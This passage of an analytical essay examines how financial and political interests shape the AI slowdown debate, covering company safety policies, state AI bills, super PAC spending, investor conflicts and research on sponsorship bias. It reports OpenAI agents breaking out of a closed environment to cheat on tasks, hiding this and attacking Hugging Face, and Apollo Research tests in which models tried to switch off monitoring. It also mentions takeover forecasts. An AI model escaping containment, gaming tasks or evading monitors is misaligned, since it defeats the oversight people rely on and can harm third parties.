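Anthropic revised the policy several times. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed a security standard the model would have to meet, excluding theft by certain sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it replaced the promise to pause with a weaker one. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed the company to publishing regular risk reports with outside review. Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping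 while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

Kaplan's argument may be right, and it describes the same prisoner's dilemma that makes Sacks's dare a poor test of sincerity. But Anthropic understood the dilemma in 2023, when it made the promise and won praise for it. A company is not really bound by a promise it can rewrite when the promise starts to restrict it, so anyone assessing a new voluntary commitment should assume that the company may revise it. In Anthropic's favour, it published the changes, and nine months after dropping the rule that might have required a delay, it delayed a training run.

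Amodei made a similar promise in his November essay. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". As with OpenAI's charter, Anthropic would decide whether its own condition had been met. A firmer promise would specify a test result that would make the company stop and an outside body that would run the test.

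### Positions on actual bills

Companies have also had to take positions on specific bills, including some close to passing. These disputes are particularly useful because they show what a company asked legislators to change.

In May 2023, soon after asking the US Senate for a licensing system, Altman said in London that OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. *Time* reported in June that OpenAI had told EU officials the previous year that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. A high-risk label would have subjected it to the Act's strictest requirements. The final Act created separate, lighter duties for general-purpose models. In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with those duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused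 to sign.

California's SB 1047, in 2024, was a harder test. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and regular outside audits for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that safety rules should come from the federal government. Google also objected. Musk supported it, although it would probably have covered his company's models.

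Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to sue over poor precautions before any disaster had occurred. After the bill's author accepted many of these changes, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The governor vetoed it. Anthropic supported the bill more than most of its competitors did, but it had first helped to weaken it.

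SB 53, which California passed in 2025, was much milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $20 billion. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, but this demanded little of the company, which already published such a framework. OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

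New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the version the legislature had passed as too broad and warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it did not apply to small companies. In December the governor signed a weaker version, closer to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it, though OpenAI's president, Brockman, had helped fund a political group that campaigned against Bores.

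The companies also disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. In early 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for federal rules that would override state ones. Amodei publicly opposed the attempt in Congress that year to bar states from enforcing their AI laws. Anthropic has since proposed federal requirements that go further than California's and New York's, including regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators.

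By this evidence, Anthropic is the most consistent supporter of regulation among the four, and OpenAI's 2026 endorsements are a bigger change from its past conduct. Musk's record is the strangest, because he supported the strictest of the American bills when it had a real chance of becoming law, while his company was late with the least demanding voluntary safeguards.

### Whether companies lobby for stricter or weaker rules

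Research on AI lobbying suggests that these disputes are fairly typical. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems politicians work on), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten described influence over academic research, and nine described companies controlling what information officials receive.

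Seventeen interviews can show how companies try to influence policy, but not how often they succeed. The interviews also took place before the leading companies began calling for a slowdown, so they are partly out of date.

Two studies from 2026 used written material. One coded 249 instances of capture in 100 articles. This produced many more examples than the interviews did, but it has the same weakness as any collection of famous cases. Journalists write about lobbying that seems improper or successful, so the count is a poor measure of how often companies try and fail. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 public comments, which let researchers compare what many organisations asked for, including organisations that no journalist wrote about. However, comments leave out private meetings, and companies that know their comments will be public may make their less popular requests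 elsewhere.

On actual bills, the large AI companies mostly asked for weaker rules, later rules or a single federal rule in place of several state ones. Neither this record nor the concerns of Wei's experts fit well with the simple version of the capture story, in which large companies demand strict rules in order to drive out small ones. Capture in the broader sense still covers these requests, because an industry that talks legislators out of a useful safety law has shaped the rules in its favour, just as one that shuts out its competitors has.

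Opposition to SB 1047 does not refute the more careful version of the theory, because a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would also have opposed the bill. It exempted cheaper models, so it would have burdened the large companies without driving out many small ones. Stronger evidence for Sacks's charge would be a large company lobbying to remove an exemption for small developers, or to replace fines based on revenue with a fixed fee. Anthropic's June framework proposed the opposite on both points.

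The companies' record also affects how to interpret their complaints about regulation. If an AI company usually asks for weaker rules, its warning that a bill would destroy innovation is predictable, while a request for mandatory delays for its own models is more surprising. This reverses the usual suspicion about calls for regulation, but only when the rules would really restrict the company asking for them. Companies have often praised regulation in general while opposing specific bills.

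A company's private drafts and proposed amendments can show whether it is doing that. Anthropic's confidential draft bill, for example, gave the government a much narrower power to block dangerous models than Amodei asked for in public, both before and after the draft leaked. Anthropic may have written the milder version because it thought nothing stronger could pass. A legislator could test this by offering to sponsor the stronger version and seeing whether the company's lobbyists help.

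## Examining the opponents and the people with less at stake

People who oppose a slowdown can have as much money at stake as the companies asking for one. An official who asks what Anthropic would gain from a rule should also ask what the rule's opponents would lose. The official can also look for people who would gain or lose little either way, although most of them turn out to have some interest too.

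### What opponents would lose

Nvidia earns about nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres. Frontier developers use its chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and a slowdown would mainly affect training. If training accounted for 40 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales and a rule cut that portion by a quarter, total data-centre sales would fall by 10 per cent. The loss would be smaller if developers used the money saved on training to serve more customers, and larger if investors decided that the boom was over. Huang therefore had a commercial reason to dissent in September. However, Nvidia signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on the pace of development. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would share in anything they gained.

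Meta competes with the leading AI developers but is behind them, so a freeze would lock in its disadvantage, while a cap on the leaders would let it catch up. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, compares a joint slowdown to the oil exporters' cartel and writes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to take part in one. His position is consistent with both a sincere belief in competition and a fear that Meta would stay behind.

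Venture capital firms own shares in many start-ups and depend on a few of them growing enormously. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia as major investors in AI. Andreessen Horowitz raised about $15 billion for new funds in January 2026. If stricter rules cut the value of investments on that scale by 1 per cent, the loss would be $150 million, three times what the firm's two founders have given to a political network that opposes such rules. But the firm's outside investors would bear most of the loss, and some rules would protect OpenAI, in which the firm also owns shares.

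Developers of open-weight models would find certain safety rules impossible to follow. If a model turns out to be dangerous, they can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. Businesses that use open-weight models also have a commercial interest, since restrictions could deprive them of a cheap supply. According to the Global Times, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible American restrictions on Chinese models, which made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in a spring 2026 count.

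Chinese developers would gain ground if only American companies slowed down, but the export controls and the crackdown on distillation that Amodei wants alongside pacing would hurt them. That may explain why a party newspaper attacked the idea. Berkowitz reports that in September, Sacks and other American opponents made the opposite complaint, that slowing down would let China catch up. Which complaint is closer to the truth depends on whether the export controls would slow China more than pacing would slow the United States.

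Politicians have interests as well. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that President Trump's family business had become "increasingly intertwined" with the AI boom while he resisted calls to slow the technology. Trump had not put his assets in a blind trust, and he kept trading shares in office. Even a president with no investments would have a reason to hesitate to slow AI. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, and the governing party could lose votes if that spending fell suddenly.

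### David Sacks's investments

Sacks founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (NPR, via Michigan Public, 2025) reports that he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI while he shaped White House AI policy. SFist (2025) cites the *New York Times*' count of 449 and notes that his disclosures list many of these companies as hardware or software firms, even though they advertise themselves as AI companies.

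American officials normally cannot work on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House gave Sacks waivers. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that let him profit from his position. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of holdings at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His sales included stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked whether he had exceeded the time limit on his temporary post.

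These figures are a year old, and Sacks may have bought or sold since he left the post in March 2026. A count of investments also doesn't show which policies would benefit him financially. A start-up that adapts AI models for its clients would be worse off if every adapted model needed an expensive audit, the cost Sacks warns about. A start-up that sells ordinary business software might benefit from a slowdown, because it would take longer for an AI model to replace its product. An observer would need to know the size of each holding and what each company sells to tell whether a slowdown would cost Sacks money overall.

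Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found in Utah company filings that two senior executives at Craft are directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation and has repeated Sacks's warnings about regulatory capture. Craft said it was not a donor to the group and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

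Anyone with a copy of the bill can check Sacks's argument about fixed costs, so his interests matter less there than they do for his claim on CBS News that fears about AI are overblown. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who wants a pause, told NPR that Sacks's judgement bothered him more than the conflicts of interest did.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The figures below combine Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, with Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). They also include the spending totals in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and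 *Defending Our Values PAC*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light regulation, with one national set of rules overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| **Largest known donors** | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million by June; Anthropic staff, $3.2 million |
| **Raised** | $80.8 million | More than $80 million by the end of June |
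| **Spent for or against candidates** | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |

The two fundraising totals are not strictly comparable. Public First reported its own total, which includes money raised by its parent nonprofit, while Leading the Future's total leaves out an affiliated nonprofit. Neither nonprofit has to name its donors, so nobody outside Public First can identify the sources of most of its $80 million.

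*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The cryptocurrency industry spent more than twice as much, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The *New York Times* also reported in February that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Innovation Council Action pledged $100 million for the midterms, but Hashim could find no sign of the money.

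The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, in which Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. About three-fifths of that was in his favour, so the side that wanted more regulation outspent the side that wanted less. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in the general election was $4.8 million in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

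Anthropic told Public First's parent nonprofit not to spend the company's money on elections, Sledge reports. The condition may not change much, because a group that receives $20 million for its other work can shift other money it would have spent on that work to elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's main super PAC.

Anthropic's donations don't show why it wants regulation, because a company that feared its own technology would support the same candidates as one that hoped to burden its rivals. Greg Brockman's donations to a network that opposes strict regulation are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's November proposal for capability limits, which he co-wrote. He could believe in both if he wants limits to come only from the federal government or from the labs. Or he may have changed his mind, since the last donation in the tracker was in September 2025,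 almost a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Employees who warn about their own products

The AI company employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July know the technology well, but they also have a lot at stake. Many own shares in their employers, which gives them roughly the same commercial motive as the company. An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a slowdown cut the company's value by 10 per cent, and would gain the same amount if the slowdown protected the company's lead and raised its value by 10 per cent.

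Signing also required fairly little sacrifice. Stan reports that the signatories included Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Employees of those two companies took little risk by signing, because their employers supported it. The signatories also asked only for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet. The letter is therefore better evidence that concern is widespread inside the companies than that employees would accept a slowdown that cost them money. The signatures of Meta's staff mean a little more, because their company had not endorsed the letter.

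Employees who leave can send a stronger signal. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Martin notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning while still working there. A former employee may still own shares in the company, so a journalist should ask whether they do.

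### Academics, campaigners and evaluators

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left a senior job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian AI company, but warning that AI may kill people seems a poor way to promote that investment.

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback while at OpenAI. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *Forbes Australia* reported. Christiano founded the nonprofit where METR began, and until 2024 he was a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. But he has spent most of his career on the problem he is warning about, and greater public concern brings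 money and attention to that work.

Campaign groups have a similar interest, since a group that decided the danger had passed would struggle to raise money. Their donors may have other interests. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, got most of its money from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, who doesn't run an AI company. But Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in March 2023, so a cap at the level of GPT-4 would have helped it catch up. As with Musk, the potential gain doesn't show why Tallinn signed the letter.

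Independent evaluators such as METR would get more work if a law required evaluations, which could lead them to exaggerate the danger. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and free computing power. Its need to keep that access could lead it to play the danger down, so a fair account of its motives includes both incentives.

### What signatories and researchers have said about slowing down

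Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories of the 2023 letter and interviewed those who agreed. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they found that relatively few feared that AI would soon threaten humanity. Many were more concerned that competition was pushing companies to release products too quickly, which could spread disinformation or make powerful companies more powerful. Many did not expect a six-month pause to happen and signed to draw attention to the problem.

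People who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't, and the first hundred signatories were not typical of the thousands who signed later. The interviews are also dated, because the signatories were reacting to GPT-4. They still show that people who sign the same letter can disagree a lot, and that many who signed the 2023 letter were not predicting catastrophe.

Larger surveys have found researchers divided about speed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent thought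 there was at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. So some researchers who took the danger seriously must still have preferred not to slow down.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 70 per cent opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until there was a way to control it fully. Respondents who opposed a halt could still have supported a slower pace.

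AI researchers are not neutral, since their careers benefit from progress in the field. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and her colleagues contacted responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Both surveys also took place before the events of 2026, and researchers who wanted faster progress in 2023 could easily have changed their minds after the attack on Hugging Face. A new survey that asked separately about a halt, a slower pace and mandatory testing would be more useful to officials than another open letter.

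### Which evidence outsiders have examined

The case for a slowdown depends on several factual claims, and outsiders have been able to check some of them much better than others.

The claim that AI agents can escape their developers' control has the strongest outside support. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which, according to Martin's summary, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. The victim, a separate company, had little to gain from exaggerating a break-in to its own systems.

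Researchers can also run their own tests on publicly available models. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested six models from several companies. When given a goal that conflicted with what their developers wanted, five of the six sometimes schemed to achieve it, for example by trying to switch off a monitoring system. The situations were artificial and the models are now old, but anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test.

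Outsiders have partly examined the claim that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is better evidence than a press release, but a second team would need Anthropic's permission to repeat the work.

Other claims rest on company reports alone. Martin mentions an Anthropic report that described users in unnamed countries trying to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish such conversations, so readers have to trust its account of how dangerous they were. Readers also have to trust what employees say about unreleased models.

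Amodei's warning that a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months is a forecast. The incident at Hugging Face makes it more plausible, but nobody can confirm it by investigating that incident, because the forecast depends on how quickly both AI agents and computer defences improve. Someone can accept all of METR's findings and still think Amodei's dates are much too early.

### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

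Sceptics have interests of their own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company that is developing an alternative to today's language models. He would profit if investors decided that such models were a dead end, but he held that opinion well before he founded the company.

Some informed critics accept much of what the AI companies say about capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace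 of human and organisational change to determine when AI's effects arrive. They want to reform institutions, and they describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

If they are right, slowing down the best models would achieve less than its supporters hope. A hospital that needs five years to reorganise its work around AI will need about as long whether the next model arrives in March or September. Better computer security, by contrast, would help against both current and future models, including those from countries that refuse to slow down.

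Their argument is weaker against a danger that doesn't depend on adoption. Hugging Face did not choose to use the agents that attacked it. If a more capable swarm could do serious damage within a year, the fact that hospitals adopt AI slowly would not protect anyone, and extra months could be valuable because improving defences takes time. So the disagreement is largely about how soon such a swarm could exist and whether defenders could keep up with it. Kapoor and Narayanan have reputations to protect, since they wrote a well-known book about exaggerated claims for AI. But neither they nor Bommasani would obviously make money if governments followed their advice. An official can also take that advice without rejecting a slowdown.

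### Judging both sides by the same standard

People tend to look for faults mainly in arguments they already dislike. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 48 students two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Both groups found the study that supported their own view more convincing, and both ended up more confident in that view.

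Almost everyone in the dispute has an interest that somebody could find by looking, so a person who checks only one side's interests could get every fact right and still have a distorted picture. A supporter of a slowdown may know exactly how many AI investments Sacks kept but not know that Tallinn invested in Anthropic. An opponent may bring up Anthropic's share price in every argument and never mention Nvidia's.

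In a later experiment, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that telling people to be fair did not help much. It worked better to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Someone who distrusts Sacks could ask whether they would also distrust a safety campaigner who wanted mandatory audits and owned shares in 449 auditing firms. Someone who distrusts Amodei could ask whether they would believe Huang if he said AI was safe.

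Readers can also easily overestimate how many people have reached a conclusion independently. The leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay in September are his competitors, but some of their companies also make money from Anthropic. The Global Times reports that Anthropic pays Musk's SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025. Agreement from a supplier and a shareholder is less surprising than agreement from companies that are only rivals.

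The organisations that study AI safety also have close ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though the couple have since moved those shares to a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, has received much of its funding from Coefficient Giving and has worked with Anthropic on research.

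Opponents of regulation also have personal and political connections. Michigan Public reports that when the *New York Times* wrote about Sacks's investments, dozens of his friends in the technology industry defended him online. The third director of Innovation Council Action, alongside the two Craft executives, appears to be a fundraiser for Vice-President JD Vance.

People who agree about a danger, or about the harm that regulation does, tend to work together, so such ties are not evidence of dishonesty. But a reporter who quotes Christiano, METR and Redwood Research may be quoting people who have discussed the same evidence with one another for years. For another opinion, the reporter would probably learn more from a security specialist at a company that AI agents have attacked, or from a government evaluator.

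## How far financial interests distort claims in other fields

Almost everyone in the AI dispute has something to gain or lose, so it would help to know how much such interests usually change people's conclusions. Hardly anyone has measured this for AI, but medical researchers have done so for decades, because they often have dozens of studies of the same question and can compare those by authors who took a company's money with the rest.

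### Reviews of passive smoking

Some of the largest differences come from research on tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Reviews summarise existing research, so the reviewers were mostly looking at the same evidence. Two assessors rated each review's quality without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero counted reviewers as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they had known industry funding or had taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

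Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 31 of 106 reviews on the health effects of passive smoking. Twenty-nine of their reviews (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the other 75 (13 per cent). Article quality, peer review, topic and year of publication did not explain the difference.

After allowing for those factors, Barnes and Bero calculated an odds ratio of 88.4. Affiliated authors were only about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm (94 per cent compared with 13 per cent). The odds ratio is much larger because it compares the odds of finding no harm, which were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for everyone else. The first is roughly 90 times the second. The size of the odds ratio is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because so few affiliated authors found any harm.

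The study can't show that money changed anybody's mind, because tobacco companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and then paid them. That possibility matters to an author accused of selling an opinion, but much less to someone deciding whether to rely on the review. Passive smoking does cause disease, so the industry-affiliated authors were nearly always wrong, however they formed their opinions.

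### Drug trials

Company money usually makes a smaller difference in drug research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, is the latest review of the subject from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

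Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 industry studies would. The confidence intervals were fairly narrow (1.17 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions), though Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

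Industry studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment), so poor methods did not explain the gap. However, their conclusions were less likely to match their own results.

A company can get a flattering result from a well-run trial. It can compare its drug with too small a dose of a competitor's, or choose to measure the symptoms that its drug treats best. It can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues checked how 74 antidepressant trials registered with American regulators had been reported in journals. The regulators had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. As a result, 94 per cent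 of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, while the regulators had judged only 51 per cent of all 74 positive.

Part of Cochrane's gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies rarely pay for a large trial unless they have good reason to expect success, whereas a university may test a drug because nobody knows whether it works. But company control still seems to matter in recent research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials that companies funded alone and 80 per cent of those they funded jointly with others. Both figures are probably higher than for ordinary trials, because researchers tend to cite successes.

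### How doctors react to a company's name

*A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether doctors correct for this bias. The researchers gave 269 American physicians short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or did not mention funding.

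The odds that a physician would prescribe a drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. If 60 per cent would have prescribed a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 44 per cent would have prescribed it after a company-funded one. Rigour mattered more than funding, as the odds of prescribing were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one.

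Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the physicians had discounted strong industry-funded trials about as much as weak ones. Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the journal that published the study, argued in a responding editorial, *Believe the Data*, that trials should be judged by their design and analysis. But Cochrane's review gives the physicians a reasonable defence, because if company trials tend to overstate benefits for reasons that do not show up in their methods, good methods are not enough to remove the doubt.

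The experiment probably exaggerates how suspicious doctors are at work. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying reactions to funding. A doctor reading a journal between appointments may not notice the funder. A 2014 experiment with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that disclosure greatly affected their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

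### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change what the adviser says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Half the students acted as advisers and could examine each jar closely. The rest were estimators, who read an adviser's suggestion and then saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds. Estimators earned more for being accurate. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, a note in large type disclosed this conflict to the estimator.

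| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made the advice worse. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $3 more than they privately believed, while those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $7 more. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the suggestion than those who didn't, but the difference was less than $2.50, too little to offset the $4 increase.

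After disclosure, the estimators' guesses were close to the true value on average, but individual guesses were further off because they were more spread out. For example, if two people guess $10 and $26 for a jar worth $18, their average is right but each is wrong by $8. The estimators knew they should distrust the number they were given, but had little idea how much.

The students generally undervalued the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that avoided this problem by using local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to copy out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly,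 but disclosure still affected each side's earnings similarly.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest could lead advisers to give more biased advice, for two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel that a listener who knows about the conflict has had fair warning, which Cain and colleagues call moral licensing.

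People find it hard to ignore a number even when they know it is unreliable. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as what the population of the United States was. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected their answers, and a warning that they came from someone trying to push their answers up or down made no significant difference. Amodei's forecast that AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months may have a similar effect on people who distrust him. An official could guard against this by writing down an estimate before reading the company's.

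Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, however, bias is often unintentional. Karpf sees Amodei as someone who means what he says but puts commercial ambition first, which is closer to the medical case. A company that admits it would profit from a rule deserves some credit for candour, but the admission does not correct its advice, and listeners have little basis for judging how large a correction to make.

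### Speakers who argue against their own interest

People find a speaker more convincing when the speaker seems to have nothing to gain. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an argument about the powers of the courts and attributed it to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

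In a 1978 study by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, students read a political candidate's case against a company that was polluting a river. Some expected him to take that side because of his background or because he was addressing environmentalists. Others expected him to favour business because they knew of his ties to it or believed his audience was pro-business. The second group thought he was less biased and found him more persuasive.

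Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished two kinds of bias that a listener might suspect. A speaker with a knowledge bias has a distorted picture of the facts, perhaps from spending years among people who share one opinion. A speaker with a reporting bias knows the facts but won't state them frankly to a particular audience. Critics of the AI companies usually suspect a reporting bias, such as a chief executive exaggerating danger to get a favourable law. A knowledge bias is at least as plausible for researchers who have spent their whole careers on AI safety, and a share sale would not be evidence for or against it.

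VandeHei and Allen reasoned like Walster's students when they suggested believing companies that ask for limits on themselves. But the students knew what the criminal stood to gain or lose, while an AI company's interest depends on the specific rule. Someone who thinks only of lost sales will see Amodei as arguing against his own interest, like the criminal who asked for stronger courts. Someone who hears the same speech but thinks of Anthropic's lead over smaller rivals will see him as serving his own interest, like a prosecutor who asks for more power.

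A speaker can also take advantage of this effect. Cain cites 2005 research by Molly Mercer in which managers who released bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. The experiments on courts and pollution measured only persuasion, not whether people who argue against their own interest are more often right.

### Whether people believe the AI companies

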